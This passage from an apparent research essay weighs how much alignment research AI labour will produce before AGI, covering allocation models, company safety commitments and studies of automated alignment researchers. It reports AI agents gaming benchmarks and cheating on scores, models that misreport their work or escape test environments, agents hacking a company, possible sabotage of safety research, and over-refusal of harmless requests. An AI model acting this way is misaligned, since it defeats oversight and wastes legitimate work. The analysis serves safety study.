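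Later use by other researchers is the best evidence that a result matters, because people rarely build on work that is wrong or trivial. But researchers can take years to absorb an important paper, so if AGI arrives in 2030, most of the use of work from 2028 and 2029 will come afterwards. AI systems could build on each other's results within days, but by citing one another they could inflate this measure as easily as they inflate the number of papers.

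In mathematics and some of computer science, counting verified answers to existing questions is a reasonable way to judge whether AI-accelerated research has exceeded all earlier human research. How much those answers are later used can serve as a check on their importance. No comparable count exists for biology or medicine, where a result becomes reliable only after laboratories or clinics have tested it. AI might therefore produce more plausible findings in these fields than all earlier researchers did, years before anyone knew how many were true.

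## How the split between alignment and capabilities changes what gets done

AI systems could do more research before AGI than people have ever done and still make little progress on alignment, because their developers may use nearly all of the labour to make AI more capable. Speeding up the research doesn't change that split.

### Why speed alone doesn't help

Suppose AGI arrives once researchers have done a further amount *K* of capabilities research, as in the fixed-amount case from earlier. A share *s* of all research labour goes to alignment and the rest to capabilities, and an hour of labour is equally productive in both. By the time the capabilities researchers finish, the alignment researchers have done

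*K* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

This model is deliberately simple and is not a published forecast. It leaves out research speed because speed doesn't change how much alignment research gets done before AGI. If AI makes all research ten times as fast, alignment researchers do ten times as much per year but have a tenth as many years.

With 5 per cent of the labour, alignment gets about 0.05*K* of research before AGI. With 20 per cent it gets 0.25*K*, and with 50 per cent, *K*. Raising the share from 20 to 50 per cent is only a 2.5-fold increase, but it quadruples the alignment research done before AGI, because taking labour away from capabilities also makes AGI take 60 per cent longer to arrive.

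If AI speeds up one kind of research more than the other, the amount of alignment research done changes in proportion. When AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold and alignment research threefold, developers who put 20 per cent of their labour into alignment produce only 0.075*K* of alignment research. They would have to put in about 45 per cent to get back to 0.25*K*.

| Share of labour on alignment | Equal speed-ups | Capabilities 10×, alignment 3× | Capabilities 3×, alignment 10× |
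|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05*K* | 0.016*K* | 0.18*K* |
| 20% | 0.25*K* | 0.075*K* | 0.83*K* |
| 50% | *K* | 0.3*K* | 3.3*K* |

Whether AI-era alignment research exceeds all earlier alignment research therefore depends on *K* as well as on the share. If AGI takes another 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work (a guess), a 5 per cent share produces about 5,300 researcher-years of alignment work, well above the 2,000 assumed earlier for the whole field before 2023. With the tenfold and threefold speed-ups, the same share produces the equivalent of only 1,600, so the claim fails even for this small field.

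The share of AI labour that goes to alignment also matters much more in some years than in others. If AI labour grows 25-fold a year, 96 per cent of the labour before AGI falls in the last 12 months. If a company gave alignment a large share now but a small one in that last year, alignment's share of the total would be close to the small one.

### Which research AI speeds up first

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research. It uses two scenarios to show why the order matters. In the first, AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030 but doesn't greatly speed up alignment research until 2032. In the second, alignment research benefits first, in 2030, while capabilities research depends on bigger computers and continues at its present pace until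 2032.

Suppose that in 2030 AGI is still 20 years of capabilities progress away at today's pace. If only capabilities research speeds up tenfold, AGI arrives in 2032, when alignment has advanced by about two years. If only alignment research speeds up tenfold, then by 2032 alignment has advanced by 20 years and capabilities by two. If capabilities research then speeds up tenfold too, the remaining 18 years of capabilities progress take 1.8 years, during which alignment advances by another 18. Alignment has then advanced by 38 years when AGI arrives, instead of two.

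The forecast is closer to the first scenario. Its author and three models (Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT) each scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors that make research easier to automate. The author then averaged the scores, giving their own more weight than the three models' combined. The table shows the average for each group of five areas.

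| Factor | Weight | Safety research | Capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour rather than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk that the AI sabotages it | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Data to train AI on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
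| **Weighted average** | | **5.21** | **6.45** |

Feedback makes the largest difference. Researchers can measure a gain in training efficiency by timing a training run, but they may not know for years whether an idea in alignment theory is any good. The sabotage factor reflects the worry that a misaligned AI system would have a reason to do bad work on methods for controlling AI, but little reason to do so on making AI faster.

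The scores for alignment and capabilities research overlap. Tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93) and AI control (5.78), which tries to stop untrusted AI systems from doing harm, both score higher than new algorithms for the initial training of models (5.37), because those algorithms need so much compute. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04.

The ranking is also fairly robust to the weight on compute, the most disputed factor. Compute is safety research's one big advantage, and it almost cancels the disadvantage in feedback. But the two averages would be equal only if the weight on compute rose from 2.5 to about 5.4. A weight that high could be right if a shortage of compute limits capabilities research as severely as some of the evidence on compute bottlenecks suggests.

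The author spent about a week on the forecast, asks readers to treat its conclusions as tentative, and says they are sensitive to the weights. The scores don't account for how well each kind of work divides among many workers, and they rank areas without showing how much the speed-ups would differ. A commenter objected that the capabilities areas all belong to the current way of building AI, and that finding the transformer took more creativity than tuning one does. The author agreed that the forecast matters much less if AGI comes from a different approach.

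Still, the order seems more likely than not, given how much more of capabilities research a computer can check.

The forecast also lists ways to change the order. Researchers could devise measurable scores for more safety problems, publish their failed experiments and write detailed research proposals that AI systems can carry out. A company could use each new model only for safety research during its first month. If new models arrived every six months and the company normally gave safety 5 per cent of its AI labour, that rule would raise the average share to about 21 per cent and increase the amount of safety research done before AGI about fivefold. The true gain would be smaller, because the company could keep using the previous model for capabilities during that month.

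### Work that has to happen in order

The model so far counts every researcher-year equally, regardless of who does the work or when. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in which this is badly wrong.

Suppose aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. Soares says it would more realistically take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four chains of reasoning that take 25 years each, however many people help.

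Judged only by the total amount of work, the 500 alignment researchers assumed earlier for 2023 would need just two years. But the four chains mean the work takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves only 24, even if it completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work at once.

Soares uses the example against researchers who defend work that advances capabilities on the grounds that it advances alignment more. In the simple allocation model, those researchers are right. Suppose alignment now gets a quarter as much work as capabilities, and a new project produces two units of alignment progress for every unit of capabilities progress. The project raises the ratio of alignment to capabilities, so more alignment research is done by the time of AGI. Soares replies that the project also leaves fewer years before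 AGI, and that alignment is short of time.

He expects studies of how existing models behave to be easy to split among researchers, since many people can observe a model at once, but theoretical work to be hard to split. He thinks fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts, and that finding better ones can take a new generation of researchers who were trained in the old concepts but are young enough to think beyond them. He says even 25 years is an optimistic estimate for this to happen several times.

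Soares was writing about people, but AI systems could think faster as well as in greater numbers. Thinking faster reduces the time a chain of reasoning takes, which adding more thinkers doesn't do. At the 57-fold speed in *AI 2027*, 25 years of thinking would take about five months, and at ten times human speed it would take two and a half years.

The chains would also need only four copies to work on them, or a few hundred if a developer wants many attempts at each. In Soares's example, then, the share of labour on alignment matters less than whether an AI system good enough for conceptual work exists at least five months before AGI. That condition is hard to meet, because in the tenfold forecast, alignment theory is automated last.

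Thinking speed may not be the only constraint either. If a fifth of each chain is spent waiting for experiments, or for other people to understand and accept an idea, 25 years shrink only to a little over five. An AI system trained on the existing literature may also inherit its wrong concepts. No one knows whether a newer model would escape them, as Soares hopes a new generation of people would.

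### Saving a lead for the end

Lukas Finnveden, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, has described how a cautious group of developers could get around the formula. Suppose the group is *X* months ahead of everyone else. It advances as fast as its rivals until its AI systems are very productive researchers but not yet too dangerous to use. Then it stops capabilities research and puts all its AI labour into alignment until the others catch up. During those months the share is 100 per cent, and *K* doesn't grow.

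His calculation uses a model trained for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of early 2023. After training, the same chips could produce about 20 million tokens a second. He assumes that 100 tokens do as much for alignment as one second of a human researcher's work, a number he says he more or less made up. On these assumptions, each month of lead provides the work of 15,000 researchers for 15 months. (His inputs seem to imply about 46,000 researchers, but they are so rough that the difference hardly matters.) That is nearly 19,000 researcher-years, more than nine times the field's assumed total before 2023.

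Because AI labour grows so quickly, redirecting it to alignment achieves the most just before AGI. At 25-fold growth a year, a month of redirected labour at that point equals 25 months of it a year earlier. But the AI systems are also most dangerous then, so a group that misjudges when to stop could lose everything it hoped to gain.

Finnveden lists further problems. If rivals steal the model, the lead disappears at once, and the group has only sped up its less careful competitors. Training is expensive, so the group may have to sell access to its models, which reveals how they work. Human supervisors may be too few or too slow to keep up with the research. The plan also needs a company to give up a commercial advantage when it is worth most, which few would do without a prior commitment or government pressure.

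He doesn't recommend relying on this. He expects superintelligence within months or years once AI speeds up alignment research more than threefold, and considers a collective slowdown much safer. Still, his argument shows that willingness to stop at the right time could matter more than the average share over the whole period.

### Does it help to get there sooner?

Byrnes (2023), in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, argues against hurrying to the final phase, even if alignment research will be far more productive then. He argues that hurrying has the same effect as putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for some years and then waking them up. The final phase will come anyway, and researchers could use the years before it.

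He also rejects the milder view that funders should save their resources for later, when researchers will know what AGI looks like. Those researchers will have little time, because if they delay deploying AGI, someone less careful may deploy it first. Training new staff and building and testing tools also take time, and people can take years to accept counterintuitive ideas. Early findings can also steer developers towards safer designs, but a developer who learns at the end that the whole approach is wrong has no time to start again.

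A commenter on Byrnes's essay imagines an extreme case in which more scientific research is done in the year before AGI than in all of earlier human history. The commenter suggests that the outcome may then depend on what proportion of the automated scientists work on alignment.

The commenter used this to argue for starting automated research soon. In early 2023, three companies had the most powerful models, and one of them, Anthropic, focused on safety. If automated research began immediately, perhaps a third of it would go to alignment. If it began two years later, five more companies might have similar models and less interest in safety, and alignment's share might be only an eighth. In the allocation model, a third gives 0.5*K* and an eighth gives 0.14*K*.

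The logic is sound, but the inputs are weak. The number of companies is a poor measure of how they use their labour, and even a safety-focused company spends much of its effort on building better models. The condition that seems hardest to meet, which is stated in the comment, is that AI systems short of AGI can produce the theoretical insights alignment needs.

Another argument for advancing capabilities sooner is that researchers can't study systems that don't exist. Sotala (2022) points out in *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* that alignment researchers learned a great deal from language models, which advances in neural networks made possible. His example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave confident but nonsensical answers to questions on which it had no information. This gave researchers a concrete, if mild, form of deception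 to study. If progress came later but faster, they would have less time with each kind of system.

Byrnes replied in a comment that this works only if more capabilities research now makes the later development of AGI more gradual. If it only moves AGI closer, alignment researchers lose time and gain nothing. Another commenter asked whether it is better to have ten years before AGI, with the relevant kind of AI available only in the last two, or six years with it available throughout.

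In 2022 the six years might have been the better choice. They look much less attractive now, because researchers already have powerful models that cheat on tasks, break out of test environments and misreport what they have done. Alignment researchers seem to have enough models to study but too little time and labour to study them.

### Leaving work for AI to finish

Researchers can try to make each hour of AI labour on alignment more productive instead of changing the share. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that theoretical work with no hope of paying off for decades is still worth starting, because AI systems could take it over. With a half-developed research agenda, people can ask the AI for something specific and rely less on its judgement about what to study.

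The argument favours subjects such as decision theory over immediately useful work. It also suggests postponing projects that are mostly engineering, since AI will soon make engineering easy.

Commenters mainly disagreed about who would run the AI researchers. One warned that if the heads of the leading companies don't respect an agenda, their AI workforce will never pursue it. Another replied that no company keeps its best methods secret for long, so outsiders will be able to use nearly equivalent models. But outsiders have far less compute. And if progress accelerates as in *AI 2027*, a 90-day delay in access could be as large a handicap as using GPT-2 when others have GPT-4.

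Another critic accepted that a half-finished paper is better than nothing but thought short timelines reduce the value of such research about tenfold. Distant theory takes time away from work on today's models or on policy, and a flawed agenda could lead AI systems to develop the wrong ideas very quickly. The critic also suspected that theorists like the argument because it justifies what they were already doing. That may be true, but writing down a problem clearly takes little work compared with the research it could guide.

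### The shares that companies give to alignment

OpenAI made the best-known promise about the split in July 2023, when it said its new Superalignment team would get "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later the company disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that six people familiar with the team's work said it never received close to that amount. OpenAI assigned the team much less in the quarterly budgets and routinely refused its requests for more.

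One of the six said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent in each, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of it in the last year. If those percentages were shares of research labour, 20 per cent would give 0.25*K* and 5 per cent would give 0.05*K*. Leaving most of it until the last year could be done in good faith, since AI labour may be much more useful by then. But the promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its compute has grown tenfold since, that 20 per cent equals 2 per cent of what it has now.

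In August 2024 Sam Altman restated the commitment as at least 20 per cent of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. This promise is much easier to keep, because safety efforts can include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, a standard AI chip. Twenty per cent of that would be 340,000, which would be an enormous amount for alignment research alone. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown that would show whether alignment research gets that much.

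In August 2026, news reports said that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its most capable models adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. As Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains, this doesn't mean OpenAI spends 20 per cent of its chips, budget or researchers on alignment. Monitoring makes capabilities research more expensive and so may delay AGI a little, but it adds no alignment research unless people use the extra time for it.

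The share appears much smaller when measured by staff. Olson (2026) made a rough count for Bloomberg in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 full-time safety staff among the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

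An alignment share of 3.4 per cent gives 0.035*K*, but the 11,000 include salespeople, lawyers and others who do no research. If only a third were researchers and engineers working on models, the share would be about 10 per cent and the result 0.11*K*. Safety staff also work on misuse and product policy, though, which would lower the share. Between 3 and 10 per cent seems a fair guess for the alignment share of these companies' human labour.

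Publications are a worse guide. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort the companies' research output by title. It cautions that a list of papers isn't comparable with the posts a company chooses for its website. Companies also have reasons to publish safety research and keep their best capabilities research secret, so published work probably exaggerates safety's share of their research.

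Outside the companies, few people work on technical AI safety, but the number is growing. One estimate put the field at about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 600 in 2025, close to the 25 per cent annual growth assumed earlier. Research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete their programmes in 2026, far more than the field employs. Funding is scarcer than trained people. In February 2026 the British government announced that a fund for alignment research had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and was supporting 60 projects in eight countries (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition*). If a researcher costs £150,000 a year, the fund pays for 180 researcher-years.

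No company publishes the share of its AI labour that goes to alignment, which will soon be the number that matters most. By the rough estimate from earlier, Anthropic's agents probably supply between 1,300 and 13,000 researcher-years a year. Alignment would get between 65 and 650 of those researcher-years at a 5 per cent share, and between 260 and 2,600 at 20 per cent. At the upper end of the estimate, the difference between those two shares is already more alignment labour than the entire human field supplies.

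### Attempts to change the ratio

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about automated AI research. It warns that capabilities could accelerate until no one can understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

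The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both companies welcomed the letter, and Altman said it might be necessary to pace development so that society has time to adapt (Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

The letter doesn't call for a slowdown yet, which Mowshowitz thinks is why so many people could sign it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he notes that it separates preparing to intervene from intervening. The signatories disagree about what should follow. One from Google, quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but prefers having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis.

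In the allocation model, an agreed pace could raise alignment's share of research, and it would also move the world towards the fixed-date case, in which faster research does add to what people know about alignment before AGI. But the rules setting the pace would have to exempt alignment research, or they would slow it too.

OpenAI has already slowed itself down several times. After its agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Fortune, 18 August). In November it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

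How much such a pause adds to alignment depends on what the staff and the chips do in the meantime. If a company normally devotes 5 per cent of its labour to alignment and switches to 100 per cent for two weeks, it gets 40 weeks' worth of its usual alignment research. If only its alignment researchers work on alignment, as before, it gets two weeks' worth. OpenAI describes its pauses as time to meet its safety standards, and the work included rebuilding the isolated systems in which it trains models. That work was necessary, but most of it was security rather than alignment research.

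Holding back a release may not slow capabilities research, because the company can still use the model internally and move the chips that would have served customers to research. A pause by one company also does little to delay AGI if its rivals are only weeks behind, which is the problem the letter describes.

Promises about safety are hard to verify from outside. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. That month, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal systems (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September. The evaluators will examine how models behave and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch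 bad behaviour. None of their announced assignments covers how the company divides its compute between alignment and capabilities. If OpenAI repeated its 2023 promise, outsiders would therefore still depend on leaks to learn whether the company was keeping it.

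## Whether AI systems can do alignment research that people can rely on

Developers could give alignment half of their AI labour and still learn little if nobody could tell which results were right. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 findings about how to make models safe, and 800 are correct. If a developer's case that a new model is safe relies on ten of these findings, picked at random, there is only an 11 per cent chance that all ten are correct.

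If a check catches 90 per cent of the wrong findings and lets through 95 per cent of the right ones, 760 of the 780 findings that pass are correct, and the chance that all ten hold rises to 77 per cent. Producing 100,000 findings instead of 1,000 changes neither probability, because they depend only on how good the research and the checking are.

### An AI just good enough to help

In 2022 Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed that people might not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could aim for a "minimal viable product", a term software companies use for the simplest useful version of a product. For alignment, this would be an AI system aligned enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems.

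Leike thought such a system wouldn't have to be close to perfect. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more ideas at once. It also wouldn't need access to the open internet or have to reveal everything it knew. He found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with a good one, so people could ask a model for a million ideas and keep the best. He argued that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI's help, they won't adopt good proposals from human researchers either.

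The main danger he saw was that an AI system able to do alignment research might be very similar to one that speeds up capabilities research even more. OpenAI's Superalignment team tried a version of the plan. According to *24* (2023), an AXRP podcast interview with Leike, the team meant to have its automated researcher solve the rest of the alignment problem within four years.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses Leike's term for something more demanding, an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that this is a better target than aligning a superintelligence directly, because a safe AI researcher should be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence. People might also be able to build the researcher but need its help to build a safe superintelligence.

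### How the plan could fail

Even a safe AI researcher might not solve alignment. If no amount of research at the level of top human experts can solve it, Carlsmith thinks people would have to refrain from building superintelligence or find ways to enhance human researchers. Research that would have worked could also fail because developers ran out of time or didn't give it enough computing power, money and staff. He considers these practical failures extremely serious and says he has no sophisticated solution to them, because someone has to do the work and make the time.

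Developers might also fail to get a safe AI researcher in the first place. Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of escaping human control would be capable of top-level alignment research as well. He therefore concentrates on cases where an AI has the ability but developers can't safely get it to do the work, for one of these reasons:

- **Too little data.** Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback.
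- **Too little effort.** AI systems do best at tasks their developers have worked hard to make them good at, and nobody may have done this for alignment.
- **Sabotage.** An AI that is secretly seeking power could deliberately do poor research or hold back its best work.
- **Poor evaluation.** People may be unable to tell good research from bad.

Evaluation can fail even if the AI has no hidden aims. A model trained on people's approval may learn to flatter them or cheat on tests, and sometimes people can't judge its answers.

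Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that these problems also affect capabilities research and many other kinds of profitable work, which gives companies strong reasons to solve them. But a solution developed for, say, biology might arrive after automated AI research had already used up most of the time available for alignment.

### Judging the result and judging the process

A reader can judge whether a physics textbook is accurate by checking what it says or by finding out who wrote it and how. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation, and most real judgements mix the two. Researchers usually have good reason to think a colleague was honestly trying to get the right answer. They have much less reason to think this about an AI, so they need to check its results more thoroughly.

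AI can help with those checks if people break a large claim into small ones for different models to examine, or have models debate it. Carlsmith doubts that this always works. A large team of untrained people probably couldn't judge a new result in string theory, however finely someone divided the questions. But checking research is easier when it is only as advanced as the best human work.

Researchers judge the process by studying how a model behaves on tasks where they can check the answers, and predicting from this how it will behave where they can't. They can also examine the model's internal workings, which is called interpretability. A model that deliberately behaved well only during tests could mislead them, so detecting such models matters most when people can't check the results directly.

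### A weak teacher and a strong student

Chan and colleagues write that AI systems have beaten human experts on a safety research problem, citing Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026. In that study, AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

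The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong model would get 80 per cent after training on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 75 per cent scores 0.75, because it closes 15 points of the 20-point gap.

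Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

The comparison favors the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total, compared with perhaps 110 for two people working eight-hour days. The people tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit any number of answers for scoring, which let them adapt their methods to the test. Some found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

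The methods only partly carried over to other settings. With some retuning, the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code. The code score was still about twice the human result. Another method worked for mathematics but failed for code.

The researchers then used Anthropic's own training systems to test, on Claude Sonnet 4, a method that had earlier scored 0.78. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied it badly, because they tried only one simple way of getting the model's judgements. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them. A method that works only on those models and data adds much less to alignment than its score suggests.

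### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a wider range of problems and tested the results more strictly. The agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models:

- agreeing with a user's false belief
- complying with a disguised harmful request
- obeying instructions hidden in a document
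- seeking power it doesn't need
- lying under pressure
- making claims a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see each other's results and build on them. A monitoring model rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

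#### How the scoring works

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes:

(trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (perfect score − untrained model's score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on another, the ordinary average is 57 per cent but the geometric mean is 40. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. This rewards methods that reduce the bad behaviour in general over those that do well on a single test.

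The scoring program also rejected methods that damaged the model's knowledge, mathematical skill or ability to follow instructions, but only when the loss was too large to be measurement error, so small losses could pass.

#### What the agents achieved

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further tests still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with these methods also did better than untrained models in almost every test with Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to draw bad behaviour out of another over several turns of conversation.

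For the human comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had one attempt and never saw a result. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, which inflates it. If all 150 were equally good and the score had a typical error of three points, the top method would still score about eight points above the average by chance. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the capability check, so the agents had little to beat. A researcher might have fixed a failed idea after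 running even one test.

Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents closing 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers closing 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average of six people's ideas. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human one. That implies the best human idea closed roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the gap, so the agents' advantage is real but much smaller than the chart suggests.

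The agents' lower cost is a clearer advantage. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a researcher earned $150. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, plus the training chips, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours. Chen and colleagues suggest having people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

#### Who chooses the direction

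Wen and colleagues' agents improved much faster when each started with a different research direction. Otherwise, they soon converged on a few similar approaches. Import AI (2026) said that people's only meaningful role in that research was proposing directions.

In the newer study, 30 runs that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own. But every agent had access to published human research, and 98 per cent of the methods for reducing flattery used the same published technique. The agents were good at improving known ideas, which is useful but only weak evidence that they could start a new line of research.

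People also still chose which failures to work on and built the benchmarks, and that work mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues gave agents one benchmark for resisting hidden instructions, the best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on it. The same method closed only 2 per cent of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 12 per cent on another. In a similar experiment with harmful requests, some rejected methods scored very well largely because they made the model refuse harmless requests too.

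Even several good benchmarks may stop being informative after a point. For deception, the top-ranked method did no better in the Petri tests than one from the middle of the ranking. Chen and colleagues compared only four methods for each of two failures, so they can't tell whether gains had stopped or only become small.

#### From small models to a leading one

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 per cent of the gap. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72 per cent in the released Opus 4.8.

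This is the study's most relevant result for the plan of using each AI system to align the next, but also one of its least certain. The early version had already received some alignment training. The agent chose its solution using Petri, which was also used for the final score, so this was a weaker test than the main experiment's hidden benchmarks. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

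Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent reran the same model in the hope of a lucky score, and none became a method that the study reports. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that future ones might.

The researchers narrowed their claims after first publishing the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", meaning failures that people already know how to measure. Harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing for them would be slow. Five research agents can run 150 half-hour training sessions in 15 hours, but 150 three-day tests would take them three months. Alignment research could then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback often comes faster.

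### Research that no experiment can settle

Carlsmith groups research by how people check it. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| How people check it | Example from alignment | How well people judge it |
|---|---|---|
| A number that should go up or down | Making a model flatter users less | Easily, if the number measures the right thing |
| Experiments or proofs | Finding out why a training method makes models more honest | Fairly well, as in other sciences |
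| Thinking and arguing | Deciding whether a safety plan covers every serious danger | Poorly, with disagreements that last |

He calls the last kind conceptual research, which includes much of philosophy and forecasting. Both experiments gave agents a number to improve, so neither tested how well AI does conceptual research.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this gap could be catastrophic even if no AI deliberately sabotages the research. They are concerned about the final judgement of whether a new model is safe. Developers can't give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to test substitutes, such as its honesty in staged situations, and judge what the results imply about its behaviour in the real world. People may be consistently bad at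 such judgements, and an AI trained on their approval would learn to make the same mistakes.

Combining the evidence is just as difficult. Suppose a dangerous model has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of five safety tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all five is one in 100,000. But suppose all five tests depend on the same assumption, which has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and the model passes every test if the assumption is false. Its chance of passing all five is then at least 5 per cent, which is 5,000 times higher. A developer who treated the tests as independent would be far too confident, even if each test was sound on its own.

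Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to make such errors harder to find. Training rewards AI systems for work that looks right to people, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Some would be mistakes no human would think to look for. For example, an automated researcher might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model are also likely to share errors, and those errors are harder to find when there are more studies to check.

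Other sciences recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. In alignment, researchers might discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous model.

#### How much can experiments cover?

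Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks building a safe AI researcher mainly requires a lot of the kind of experimental work people already do, and probably doesn't require a major conceptual advance that experiments can't test. As models have improved, researchers have become able to test questions that once seemed purely theoretical, such as whether a model would deceive its trainers.

He does expect the later step to superintelligence to need conceptual research. But by then, automated researchers could have run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise AI, how its behaviour carries over to new tasks and what happens inside it. People could use the results to decide how far to trust an AI's conceptual work. He also finds current models decent at philosophy, and conceptual research doesn't have to wait for experiments.

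There is some evidence that AI can help people judge answers they couldn't judge alone. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people who could consult an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people without it. But the researchers knew the right answers because they chose tasks that human specialists could already do. In conceptual alignment research, even specialists disagree about what the right answers are.

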